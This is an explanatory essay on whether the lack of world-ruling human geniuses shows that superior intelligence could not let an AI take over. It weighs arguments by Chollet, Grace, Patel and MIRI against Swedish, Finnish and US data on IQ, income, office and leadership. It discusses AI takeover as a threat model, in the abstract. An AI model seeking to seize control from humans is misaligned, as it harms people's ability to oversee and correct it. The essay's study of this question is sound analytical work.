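# Do human geniuses show that intelligence alone is not enough for an AI takeover?

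## What does the argument from human geniuses claim?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the world's important decisions and humans cannot take that control back. Much of the debate about its likelihood is about whether being more intelligent than any human would be enough for a system to overpower humanity. People who think it would be enough often point to other animals. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and decide what happens to them, so a machine that exceeded human intelligence by a similar margin might decide what happens to humans.

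Sceptics reply by comparing humans with each other. People differ a good deal in mental ability, yet the most brilliant do not rule the rest. Sceptics often cite John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who did founding work in game theory and computer design. He advised a government but never headed one. If a mind like his did not gain control of the world, it is fair to ask why a somewhat better artificial mind would.

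Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some humans are far more intelligent than others.
2. No human has taken over the world by means of intelligence.
3. So greater intelligence does not by itself bring decisive power.
4. So an AI more intelligent than humans need not be able to take over.

Power here means the ability to get the outcomes one wants despite the resistance of others. Income, wealth, office and influence are partial measures of it. Granted power, such as a presidency, a property title or a legal right, exists only because other people recognise it.

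Psychologists usually measure intelligence by IQ, a test score scaled so that the population mean is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is 15. An IQ of 130 is therefore 2 SD above the mean, and 145 is 3 SD above it. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 reaches 130 and about one in 740 reaches 145. A population of eight billion with this distribution would contain roughly 11 million outliers at or above 145, so the second premise does not depend on a few famous physicists.

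The first premise is less secure than it looks, because IQ ranks people and does not measure mental ability in equal units. The scores do not show whether the step from 100 to 145 covers a large or a tiny part of the distance between an ordinary mind and the best possible one. Geniuses are "far more intelligent" than most people in rank, but it is uncertain whether they are in absolute terms. The scale also does not transfer well to machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper against ranking all minds on one line, warns that an AI's excellent result on an IQ test does not justify assumptions about what it can do on other tasks.

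### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The third step can mean two things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. On the weak reading, human-level intelligence alone is not enough for decisive power. On the strong reading, no level of intelligence is enough on its own.

Let P(I, R) be the expected power of an agent with intelligence I and a stock R of resources, allies and favourable circumstances. Plotting P against I with R fixed gives a power-intelligence curve. Takeover requires P to exceed some very high threshold T. The weak conclusion is that, for a person who starts with ordinary resources, P(I, R) stays below T for every I that humans have reached. The strong conclusion is that it stays below T however large I becomes.

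The weak conclusion follows almost directly from the premises, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is sufficient, and there are millions in history. The strong conclusion does not follow, because a curve that is low and flat up to von Neumann's level could then stay flat, climb steadily, or turn sharply upward. To reach the strong conclusion, a sceptic needs a further premise about the curve above the human range.

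That premise could take two forms. The first is diminishing returns, meaning that each further step in intelligence adds less power than the step before. A contributor to the forum LessWrong sketched how this could happen in *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* When the information needed for a decision is missing, a vastly better mind might pick an option with a 48% chance of success where a human would have picked one with 45%. The contributor suspects that most important decisions are like this, which is a conjecture, but a reasonable one to test. The second is a lack of headroom. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has none, since a competent adult plays it perfectly. Whether persuasion, military planning or company management has much headroom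 is an open question.

One can accept the weak conclusion and reject the strong one, as another forum post, *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, does. The post considers it uncontroversial that the most politically powerful people are not the smartest. It explains this by the power people are granted, comparing the situation to a world full of locks to which certain people happen to be the key. It suspects that a large enough lead in intelligence over everyone else would allow sudden jumps in power, but admits that no individual may ever have made such a jump since humans began to allocate resources by privilege.

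### Who has made the argument

An early and bold version comes from François Chollet, the inventor of the deep-learning library Keras. In 2017 he published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems and soon surpass humans. His main argument was that if the brain were the defining factor in problem-solving ability, people with IQs far outside the normal range would live lives far outside the normal scope, solve problems previously thought unsolvable, and "would take over the world". They do not, he argued, so the brain is not the defining factor. He went further and argued that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably develop no greater capabilities than a smart contemporary human, because the environment limits what any individual mind can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder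 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a leading proponent of the view that advanced AI threatens human survival, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet's conditional combines three predictions that should be considered separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered the one about unsolvable problems by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein, and he was right that they solved problems that had defeated everyone else. But his reply doesn't address the prediction about world control. Newton ran the Royal Mint, and Einstein held little institutional power. The most interesting part of Chollet's argument is this gap between some people's extraordinary intellectual results and their quite ordinary control over others.

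Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-term consequences of AI, made a more careful version of the argument five years later. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists the gaps she saw in the standard argument that superhuman AI poses an existential risk (human extinction or something comparably bad). She grants that intelligence helps an agent gain power and resources, other things equal. But money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination help too, and an AI system might have little of any of these. She also observes that the big differences in power in ordinary life do not look like differences in intelligence, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

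Most usefully, Grace separates two claims that the takeover argument tends to merge. Suppose Charlotte and David compete for control. The first claim, which might be true, is that if Charlotte has more overall control today, she will tend to have a still larger share tomorrow. The second is that if Charlotte is merely more intelligent today, she will have a larger share tomorrow even though David starts with more of everything else. The argument needs the second claim if the system taking over begins with no property, office or legal standing, and Grace knows of no reason to believe it in general. In the notation above, the first claim concerns growth in P from a high starting point, and the second compares a high I and low R with a low I and high R.

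Grace writes that AI systems that are in total slightly more capable than von Neumann probably cannot take over the world, but that systems together as capable as a million present-day human civilisations probably can. She therefore does not draw the strong conclusion. She objects that the usual argument does not establish where in the enormous range between these two levels future systems will fall. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but says she cannot see how anyone would find it overwhelmingly likely.

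The most recent prominent statement is by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He observes that the physicists are not running the world. He attributes power mainly to the authority and trust that lead large numbers of people to cooperate with someone, and he thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers built them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. His conclusion is again limited. He accepts that AI can seek power and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives a successful politician has. But companies are currently making AI more capable by training it to be very good at particular valuable tasks such as coding, and he does not think that getting better at those tasks correlates strongly with power. He instead expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways,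 so he is not predicting that humans will keep their present position.

A related argument is often made alongside this one, but it concerns motive, whereas Chollet, Grace and Patel are writing about ability. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a magazine interview, that there is no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over, and that the most intelligent humans mostly do not want to lead. When he repeated the point to TIME in early 2024, the interviewer objected that people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun's claim weakens the argument from ability more than sceptics tend to assume. To the extent that brilliant people lack power because they seldom try to gain it, their record is poor evidence that they could not have gained it.

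### The dilemma over definitions

Patel's essay begins with a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes the point and adds that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

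If we measure intelligence by success in getting one's way, then the statement that intelligence brings power is true by definition. It can't help us predict what a particular machine will do, because we would have to see whether the machine prevailed before deciding how intelligent it was. Some writers who think AI could take over accept this definition openly. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as getting one's choice despite opposition, and infers that an AI more intelligent than all humans can decide what happens whatever humans do, with "no extra argument steps necessary". That follows from the definition, but the dispute then becomes whether anything engineers know how to build would be intelligent in that sense.

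If intelligence means skill with abstract concepts, which IQ tests and mathematics exams measure, then the claim that intelligence brings power is substantive but looks weak. Patel suggests, without offering data, that extreme power might correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height. Studies do find that IQ is positively related to income and holding office, but they come nowhere near showing that the highest scorers rule.

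Confusion arises when someone uses both definitions in the same argument. For example, an observer sees AI systems improve at coding and mathematics and concludes that they are becoming more intelligent in the abstract sense. The observer then switches to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and concludes that the systems are becoming more powerful. Both definitions are acceptable, but the inference also needs an empirical claim about how far one kind of skill brings the other. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding blames unclear use of the word "intelligence" for much of the confusion about AI risk, and he seems to be right in this case.

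Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, reject the second definition as too narrow. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that nerds do not run the world and that many of the most successful humans are charismatic politicians, chief executives or pop stars. But they write that they use "intelligence" to mean the property that separates humans from mice, while their critics mean the one that separates nerds from jocks. Charisma comes from the brain as much as engineering does, so an artificial intelligence in their sense would be able to sway a crowd as well as engineer a trip to the Moon.

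Intelligence in the broad sense is the set of all the mental abilities that help an agent reach its goals, including social skill and planning. This definition answers the objection that clever people are often bad at politics, because it counts social skill as part of intelligence. It also avoids equating intelligence with either test scores or success. Two agents with equal abilities can end up with very unequal power if one of them inherits an army. Stalin was presumably intelligent in the broad sense, but he also controlled a party machine and a police state, so we need not credit all of his power to his intelligence. From here on, "intelligence" has this broad meaning unless the text says that it means test scores alone.

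Even if intelligence in the broad sense is distinct from power, the reply doesn't show how much power it brings when resources and allies stay the same. A sceptic can still argue that some people combine high intellect, charm and cunning, and that none of them has taken over the world. This version of the argument is harder to test, because IQ scores leave out much of what Yudkowsky and Soares include in intelligence, and no standard test covers all of it.

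Two further gaps remain. First, the mouse comparison concerns the whole package of human abilities, and it does not establish that AI developers will produce all of them. Patel's remark about training on coding tasks therefore still applies under the broad definition of intelligence. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay answered that an AI trained on the right data could in principle combine a great physicist's understanding with a Trump's feel for people, in thousands of cooperating instances (an instance is one running copy of a model). That may well be true, but it depends heavily on having the right data. Second, some power has to be granted by other people. Charisma may reside in a person's brain, but holding an office depends on what other people think, so even an agent with superb social abilities must still get them to recognise its authority.

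### How much the absence of ruling geniuses counts for

Whether an observation counts against a theory depends on how strongly the theory led us to expect something different. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the observation is that no outlier has ever taken over the world.

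On a steep version of the takeover view, any mind moderately superior to its neighbours soon comes to dominate them. Someone who held this view before looking at history should have expected geniuses to become powerful. Suppose, for illustration, that our actual history had only a 10% chance of happening if the steep view is true, and was certain to happen if it is false. If we start by giving the steep view a 50% probability, the history lowers it to about 9%.

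In a second version, decisive power comes only with a very large gap, for instance to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human and surpasses the best people at everything. This view implies almost nothing about von Neumann, whose abilities were far short of that. If our history has a probability of 95% under this view, the same calculation lowers the view's probability from 50% to about 49%. This is the core of MIRI's answer to Chollet. Yudkowsky says he does not see the "strong Bayesian evidence", because it is easy to imagine a world in which a vastly larger and faster brain could do a great deal and von Neumann was still no more impressive than he was in ours.

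The answer is sound, but it applies equally to geniuses who gained power, whose careers are also weak evidence about the effects of very large gaps in intelligence. The forum contributor who asked why intelligence should bring power noted that believers often cite a famous person who changed society through superior intelligence. The contributor called this survivorship bias, because millions of equally intelligent people achieved much less. A believer in the large-gap version has to give up such examples and rely instead on comparisons between species or the behaviour of AI systems.

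World takeover also seems a poor yardstick for the human data. Nobody has taken over the world by any means, including wealth, inherited office or command of a large army. By the reasoning in the second premise, none of those is sufficient either, yet nobody concludes that armies matter little to power. The absence of a genius who rules the world therefore cannot show that intelligence is a weaker source of power than the others. A fairer test would be how much more money, office and influence people gain as their measured intelligence rises, and whether the gains shrink toward the top.

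## Do people with higher IQs gain more money, office and influence?

People with higher IQs do gain more money, office and influence on average, but the relation is moderate, and its strength differs considerably between these kinds of power. Researchers usually express that strength as a correlation, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together in an exact straight line. The square of the correlation, written R², is the share of the variation in an outcome that a linear relation with IQ accounts for. If the correlation between IQ and income were 0.3, for example, IQ would account for 9% of the variation in income, and everything else, including family money, luck and measurement error, would account for the other 91%.

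Some of the best evidence comes from Sweden, which had compulsory military service for men until 2010. For decades the armed forces tested nearly every man at 18 or 19 on reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. The men took the tests before their careers began, so career success could not have raised their scores. Researchers can link the scores to later tax records and to registers of chief executives and election candidates.

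Each man received a mark from 1 to 9, in steps of half an SD, with 5 covering the middle fifth of the population. A 9 went to the top 4%, meaning everyone with an IQ above about 126, so a man with an IQ of 127 would have received the same mark as von Neumann. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one in thirty men with a 9 has an IQ of 145 or above. The Swedish data are therefore excellent for comparing average people with able ones but of very little use for studying genius.

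### Income and wealth

*Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) compared the military aptitude test scores of 7,403 Americans with their finances in 2004, when most were in their forties. They came from a nationally representative group surveyed since 1979. With various other factors held constant, each additional IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year. At that rate, a person with an IQ of 130 would earn roughly $7,000 to $18,500 more a year than an otherwise similar person with an IQ of 100.

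A psychology textbook from Macmillan gives the correlation between IQ and income in these data as 0.30. At that level, the spread of incomes among people with the same score is still about 95% as wide as in the whole population. A higher IQ makes a good income more likely, but it is a poor predictor of any one person's income.

Zagorsky found no strong relation between IQ and wealth. In Ohio State University's announcement of the study, *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), he said, "Your IQ has really no relationship to your wealth." That probably goes too far. The announcement describes a comparison between people in similar circumstances, which can miss wealth that high scorers gained by getting into better circumstances. Still, the lack of a clear relation supports the sceptics' case, because wealth is closer to power than a salary is, since its owner can use it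 to buy companies or fund campaigns.

Zagorsky also found an irregular relationship between IQ and financial trouble. The share of people who had reached their credit card limit was 7.7% among those with an IQ of 75 or below, peaked at 12.1% around 90, fell to 5.4% around 115 and then rose again. Among people above 125, 11% occasionally missed payments. Zagorsky concluded that people with slightly above-average IQs are best at avoiding financial trouble, but an irregular pattern in small subgroups is weak evidence that a very high IQ contributes to it.

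Surveys of this kind usually miss the highest earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) avoids this problem by using Swedish registers, which cover the whole range of wages. It follows 59,387 men over the 11 years around the age of 40 and gives the average cognitive test score at each level of pay. The average rises strongly with pay over most of the range, but above about €60,000 a year it levels off at roughly 1 SD above the population mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, even though they earned twice as much as the men in the top 2–3%, according to Keuschnigg's university (Linköping University, 2023).

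The researchers found a similar but weaker plateau for occupational prestige. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post about the paper, puts the start of this plateau, which is not sharply defined, at about 70 on the standard prestige scale. Occupations above 70 include doctors, judges, university teachers and heads of government, and test scores differ little between them.

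Keuschnigg and colleagues calculated the average intelligence score of men at each wage. That average can stay flat even if men with higher scores keep earning more on average, so the data do not show that IQ points beyond 115 bring no more money. The dip in scores at the very top also depends on few people. The top 1% of this sample is only about 590 men, as the lawyer who writes the blog Wash Park Prophet noted in *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023). He added that many of them had probably not reached their peak earnings, and that profits from their own businesses may matter more than wages for people this rich.

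*Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* finds that in Finland, unlike in Sweden, the relation between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top. This holds both for average earnings at a given ability and for average ability at given earnings, so the difference between the two calculations cannot explain the disagreement with the Swedish result. Until someone explains it, the Swedish plateau is better regarded as one country's finding than as a general law.

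The relation between intelligence and income also depends on the age at which researchers measure income. In *Why Two People with the Same IQ Can End Up Living Very Different Lives*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams describes work by Edwards and DeYoung that tracked the relation across adulthood. In people's late teens and early twenties, scores on tests of general intelligence barely predict earnings, and in one of the two datasets the relation is briefly negative. It becomes stronger as people get older. A study that stops at 40 may therefore understate how much more high scorers eventually earn.

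### Elected office

Politicians hold power more literally than high earners do. Standard economic models predict that politicians will be less able than average, because able people give up higher earnings elsewhere by entering politics. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) tested this on more than 200,000 people who stood for municipal or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010. The military scores were available for the men born between 1951 and 1980.

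The prediction failed, as politicians in more important offices had higher scores. Candidates who ran for a municipal council and lost scored only a little above the population, and those who won a seat scored higher. Mayors scored 0.68 SD above the average man and members of parliament about 0.84 SD above, or IQs of roughly 110 and 113. In 96% of municipalities, the elected politicians outscored the local population.

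Children from privileged homes tend to do better both on tests and in politics, so Dal Bó and colleagues accounted for family background by comparing elected politicians with their own siblings. The gap in test scores was still 70% as large as the gap with the general population. Ability therefore made a difference even among siblings, who start with much the same money, contacts and social class. This comparison is especially useful for the power-intelligence curve because it comes closer than anything else in these studies to varying ability while holding resources fixed.

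But groups with higher scores do not always have more power. Medical doctors scored highest of the groups Dal Bó and colleagues compared, and lawyers and academic social scientists also outscored the mayors. The academics had among the lowest leadership ratings, which military psychologists had assigned after an interview. Even within politics, members of parliament score higher than mayors, though Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, and municipalities spend about a quarter of Sweden's GDP.

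Swedish parties also rank the candidates on the lists used to fill seats, and only a handful of politicians have overtaken higher-ranked colleagues through personal votes. These figures therefore mostly reflect the kind of person party colleagues promote. In a country where individuals campaign for themselves, or where generals appoint the ministers, high test scores might help more or less than they do in Sweden.

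### Running companies

A chief executive of a large company directs thousands of people and a great deal of money. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2017) studied 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom headed a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The data included the men's test scores, their height, and a rating of their non-cognitive ability. Military psychologists based this rating on an interview in which they looked for social maturity, persistence, emotional stability, initiative and a willingness to take responsibility.

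The median head of a large Swedish company (one with assets above 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83% of the population on the cognitive test. That corresponds to an IQ of about 114, close to the figures for members of parliament and for roughly the best-paid tenth of employees. The typical Swede at the top of each of these three hierarchies is clearly smarter than average but far from an outlier.

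Business leaders rank higher on some other measures. Adams and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Jonathan Wai that 38.6% of Fortune 500 chief executives attended universities whose entry scores probably put them in the top 1% of ability. In Sweden, direct test scores put only 17% of large-company chief executives in the top 4%. Part of the difference may be because Fortune 500 companies are larger on average. But attending an elite university is an indirect sign of ability and also reflects family money and connections, so the direct test scores deserve more weight.

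The same chief executives stood out more in the interview rating, where the median was above 92% of the population. The researchers estimated how much each trait contributes to a man's chance of heading a company, and non-cognitive ability had a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. One centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points. Patel had more extreme power in mind than running a Swedish company when he compared intelligence with height, but at this level test scores matter considerably more than height.

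Several of the qualities that the psychologists rated in the interview belong to intelligence in the broad sense, and adding them improves predictions of who gets to the top. The median large-company chief executive ranks above 95% of the population on the weighted combination of all three traits, but more than 60,000 men in the data have a better combination than his. There are still hundreds of equally gifted men for every one who gets to the top.

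Lack of ambition cannot fully explain this. About 18,000 of the men with better combinations had gone into management, more than a hundred times the number who ran a large company, and 3,610 of them already headed a smaller one. These managers had chosen the right career and shown some desire to lead. LeCun's suggestion that clever people mostly do not want to lead therefore does not account for them, though it may be true of mathematicians.

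A rough calculation from the figures that Adams and colleagues report suggests that a man's chance of running a large company keeps rising up to the highest band of the test, without the levelling off that Keuschnigg and colleagues saw in wages. Men who scored 1 to 6 make up 75% of the population but only 31% of the chief executives of large companies, so their chance is about 0.4 times the average. The chance is about 2.4 times the average for men who scored 7, about 2.6 times for men who scored 8, and about 4 times for men who scored 9. This result is fragile because the Swedish data include only about 145 such chief executives, about 25 of them in the top band.

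Pay follows a different pattern from selection. The median large-company chief executive is in the top 0.1% of the income distribution, but the three traits together explain only about a tenth of the pay premium. Adams and colleagues found a weak, nearly linear relation between the traits and pay among chief executives. Ownership can also partly substitute for ability. Founders and heirs who ran family firms had cognitive scores about half a standard deviation lower than chief executives of firms without a controlling family.

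### Leadership in smaller groups

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004), a meta-analysis of 151 independent samples from earlier research, found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. Many samples consist of people whom an employer or a university has already selected for ability, and the correlation looks smaller in such a group because ability varies less than in the whole population. Correcting for this problem, known as range restriction, raised the correlation to 0.27. Even at the higher figure, about 93% of the variation in leadership is not explained by intelligence.

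The correlation was stronger when researchers measured intelligence by other people's impressions than when they used a written test. This may be because seeming clever helps a person lead more than intelligence itself does, or because people assume that their leaders are clever. If the second explanation is right, the impressions are partly a result of leadership and are weak evidence about its causes, so the written test results are more reliable. A correlation also measures only the straight-line part of a relationship, so an average across 151 samples could miss a benefit that fades, or even reverses, at very high scores.

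### The top 1 per cent and beyond

None of this work can separate a bright person from a genius. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, was designed to do so. It gave children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, an American university admissions test meant for 17-year-olds. The most able children would all have got nearly full marks on an ordinary school test, but the SAT was hard enough to spread out their scores. Researchers have followed the children ever since, for many years under David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow.

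In a review whose summary Stewart-Williams reproduces, Robertson, Smeets, Lubinski and Benbow conclude that ability doesn't stop mattering above some threshold. Even among adolescents in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning, greater ability led to better educational, occupational and creative outcomes decades later. The creative outcomes in this line of research are mainly patents and publications.

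Education, occupation and creative work do not measure authority over other people, so findings about them do not establish whether ability helps people gain leadership posts. The review also found that the level of a person's ability predicts how much they achieve, while the pattern of their mathematical, verbal and spatial abilities predicts the field they achieve it in. A group chosen for mathematical talent will tend to go into science and engineering, which makes it a poor sample for studying how far exceptional ability could take someone in politics, though a good one for studying patents.

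An older project chose its subjects by general IQ. In 1921 Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, began to follow about 1,500 Californian schoolchildren, most of whom had scored 135 or more. On the whole they did well in the professions, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys whom Terman tested and rejected, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize in physics. A childhood IQ score is evidently an imprecise way to find the people who will achieve the most, even in science.

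Terman's group did not produce a president either, but it was too small to show whether very high scores help people reach the highest office. Seven American presidents were born in the first quarter of the twentieth century, out of roughly 70 million births, or about one in ten million. Even if children in Terman's group had been a hundred times as likely to become president, the expected number of presidents among all 1,500 of them would have been about 0.015.

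*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) is the most direct test of whether high scores stop helping or start to hurt. The researchers combined four long-running studies with 48,558 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, and compared straight-line with curved relations between test scores in youth and later education, work, health and social life. Depending on the outcome, the scores accounted on average for between 0.2% and 25.6% of the differences between people. Allowing for a curve added only about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers found no threshold beyond which higher scores stop helping, and no support for any disadvantage. The organisation Clearer Thinking ran a similar comparison on its own data and also found mostly negligible differences between people of low, average and high IQ.

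This is strong evidence against the popular belief that IQ stops mattering above 120, but much weaker evidence about outliers. Suppose IQ scores follow a bell curve and account for 25% of the differences in an outcome. If all benefit stopped at 120, a model that allowed the line to flatten there would explain about 0.7 percentage points more of the differences than a straight line would, seven times the average improvement that Brown and colleagues found. If all benefit stopped at 145, the improvement would be about 0.005 percentage points, which no such study could detect. A representative sample of 48,558 people contains only about 66 who score 145 or higher.

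The returns to intelligence show little sign of diminishing between average ability and the top few per cent, apart from the disputed plateau in Swedish wages. This gives little support to sceptics who argue from diminishing returns. But the returns are modest and accelerate only in the Finnish earnings data, so they also give limited support to people who think intelligence could be enough for a takeover.

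### Which outcomes count as power

The studies differ both in the size of the relation and in how well they can see what happens at the top.

| Outcome | Size of the relation with test scores | Shape at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Income (US) | Correlation of 0.30; $234–616 a year per IQ point | Uncertain, because surveys miss top earners |
| Wages (Sweden) | Strong over most of the range | Average score level at about +1 SD above €60,000; Finnish data show a steeper relation instead |
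| Wealth (US) | No strong relation | No clear pattern |
| Elected office (Sweden) | Mayors +0.68 SD, members of parliament +0.84 SD | Unknown above an IQ of about 126 |
| Heading a large company (Sweden) | Median at the 83rd percentile, about +0.95 SD | Chance still rising in the top 4%, on few cases |
| Leadership in general | Correlation of 0.21 to 0.27 | A single correlation cannot show it |
| Achievement within the top 1% | Positive for education, occupation and creative work | No threshold found |

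Several of these outcomes are poor measures of power. A surgeon's salary and prestige give her little control over anyone outside the hospital. Patents and publications are even worse measures, because they show that someone solved a problem, but an employer or a government often gets the resulting power. Wealth, elected office and leadership of a large company are better measures, and their relation to test scores ranges from barely detectable to moderate.

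These data almost entirely omit informal influence. Von Neumann's advice to the American government would not appear in a register of incomes or elected offices, and a study of the Swedish kind would have recorded him as a well-paid professor. The data could therefore understate what very able people gain, particularly those who work through others.

The samples also come from unusually orderly countries. Sweden has had the top score on a standard scale of democracy since 1917, and the other large samples are American and British. A gifted Swedish mayor can win an election or a bigger budget, but he cannot keep his office once his party and the voters want him out. None of the samples contains anyone who tried to seize a state. The slopes in the table show how much ability helps people who compete for jobs, money and votes under rules that courts and tax authorities enforce. The slopes could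 be steeper or flatter for an agent willing to break those rules.

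## Why are the most powerful people rarely the most intelligent?

The most powerful people would rarely be the most intelligent even if every additional IQ point made a person more powerful. When a quality helps to produce a result but does not fully determine it, the people who do best are rarely those with the most of that quality. For example, height helps in basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall. Yet Lewis (2015) points out in *Why the tails come apart* that many thousands of American men are taller than that and do not play in the NBA. Agility and coordination matter too, and few very tall men have enough of both.

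### Two averages that are easy to confuse

Researchers can calculate the average power of people with a given IQ, or the average IQ of people with a given amount of power. The remark that presidents and billionaires are not geniuses is about the second average, but only the first can be used to estimate the power-intelligence curve. Even that estimate is rough, because people with high IQs also tend to have better-off parents.

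If IQ and power each follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.3, people who are 2 SD above the mean in either one are on average only 0.6 SD above the mean in the other.

Marko Terviö, an economist at Aalto University, calculated both averages for Finland after the Swedish study reported that test scores level off among top earners. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) used the military test scores of men born between 1962 and 1974 and their average earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. When he grouped the men by earnings, the average score was flat up to about the 40th percentile of earnings and then rose more and more steeply. Men in the top 1% of earners averaged the 80th percentile of test scores, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. When he grouped them by score instead, the average earnings rank rose almost in a straight line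 between the 15th and 90th percentiles of scores, and slightly faster above that.

Neither direction suggests diminishing returns, but the top scorers and the top earners are mostly different people. Men in the top 1% of scores were among the top 1% of Finnish wage earners in only 11% of the years Terviö examined. His data can't distinguish the very rich from other top earners, because the statistical office had replaced every wage in the top 1% with the median of that group.

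He later extended the work to Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), describes very similar results for more than 350,000 men in each country. The relationship between scores and earnings was steepest at the top, whether the men were ranked by score or by earnings, so Sweden now looks like the exception. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any men with the lowest scores were among the top earners.

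A plateau in average scores would still be some evidence of diminishing returns. The blogger persistentruminator points out in *IQ & Income* that if an IQ above 115 greatly increased earnings, the average IQ of top earners should also be above 115. But this evidence is indirect, and average income at each score is a better measure where the data allow it.

In *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) examined how cognitive ability relates to labour and capital income among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975. Men who scored 1 SD higher on a cognitive test had about 22% higher labour earnings and about 80% higher capital income (interest, dividends and realised capital gains). When they compared brothers, the relation was still more than twice as strong for capital income as for labour earnings. These results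 support the value of intelligence more than Zagorsky's study, which found no clear relation between intelligence and wealth in the United States. However, the comparison leaves out men without any capital income, and for men with only a little, 80% more would not buy much influence.

### How the numbers work out at the top

Lewis explains the mismatch with a simple model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. Suppose ten people are 4 SD above the mean in intelligence and about 500 are 3 SD above it. The most conscientious of the ten will typically be about 1.5 SD above the mean in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 SD above it, for a total of 6. The richest person therefore probably comes from the less intelligent group, because that group is so much larger. Lewis also considers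 whether extreme intelligence has hidden drawbacks, but the model produces the mismatch without assuming any.

The same reasoning applies to the whole world. Power does not follow a bell curve, so we rank everyone by power and give each person the bell-curve score that matches their rank. We assume that IQ and this power score are jointly normal, so average IQ rises in a straight line with the score, and the spread around that line is the same at every score. A correlation of 0.3 is a reasonable starting point because it is close to IQ's correlations with income and leadership.

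The most powerful of 8 billion people will be about 6.3 standard deviations (SD) above the mean in power. With a correlation of 0.3 between power and IQ, their expected IQ is 100 + 15 × 0.3 × 6.3, or about 128, with an SD of about 14 points around that figure. About one person in 30 has an IQ of 128 or higher.

In this model, someone with an IQ of 160 is nearly 300 times as likely as a random person to be the most powerful human. But only about 250,000 people score 160 or above, compared with nearly 8 billion who score lower, so the chance that one of the 250,000 holds the top position is about 1.4%. The most intelligent person alive would be more than 10,000 times as likely as a random person to hold it, but would still have only one or two chances in a million.

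The results depend heavily on the correlation.

| Correlation between IQ and power | Expected IQ of the most powerful person | Advantage of a person with an IQ of 160 over a random person | Chance that the most powerful person has an IQ of 160 or more | Average power of people with an IQ of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 109 | About 10 times | 0.04% | +0.4 SD |
| 0.3 | 128 | Nearly 300 times | 1.4% | +1.2 SD |
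| 0.6 | 157 | About 3,600 times | 40% | +2.4 SD |

If the correlation were 0.6, the person in the top position would often be an outlier in intelligence, so the absence of ruling geniuses is some evidence that the correlation is weaker. It is not evidence that intelligence stops helping, because in all three rows each additional IQ point improves a person's chances of reaching the top.

The most intelligent person would usually also be the most powerful only if intelligence and power were very closely correlated. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why the tails come apart* ran simulations in which the same individual came first on both measures more than half the time only if the correlation exceeded about 0.95. In a larger group, the correlation would have to be even higher.

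The Nordic data do not fit the assumption of joint normality very well. With a correlation of 0.3, that assumption implies that median earners score 0.8 SD below the top 1% of earners and 0.8 SD above the bottom 1%. In Finland and Norway, the gap is about 1 SD at the top and only about 0.5 SD at the bottom. If power is related to intelligence in the way earnings are in those countries, the most powerful person is probably somewhat more intelligent than the table suggests, though there are no data on whether the steeper slope continues beyond the top 1%.

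### A simulation that mixes up the two directions

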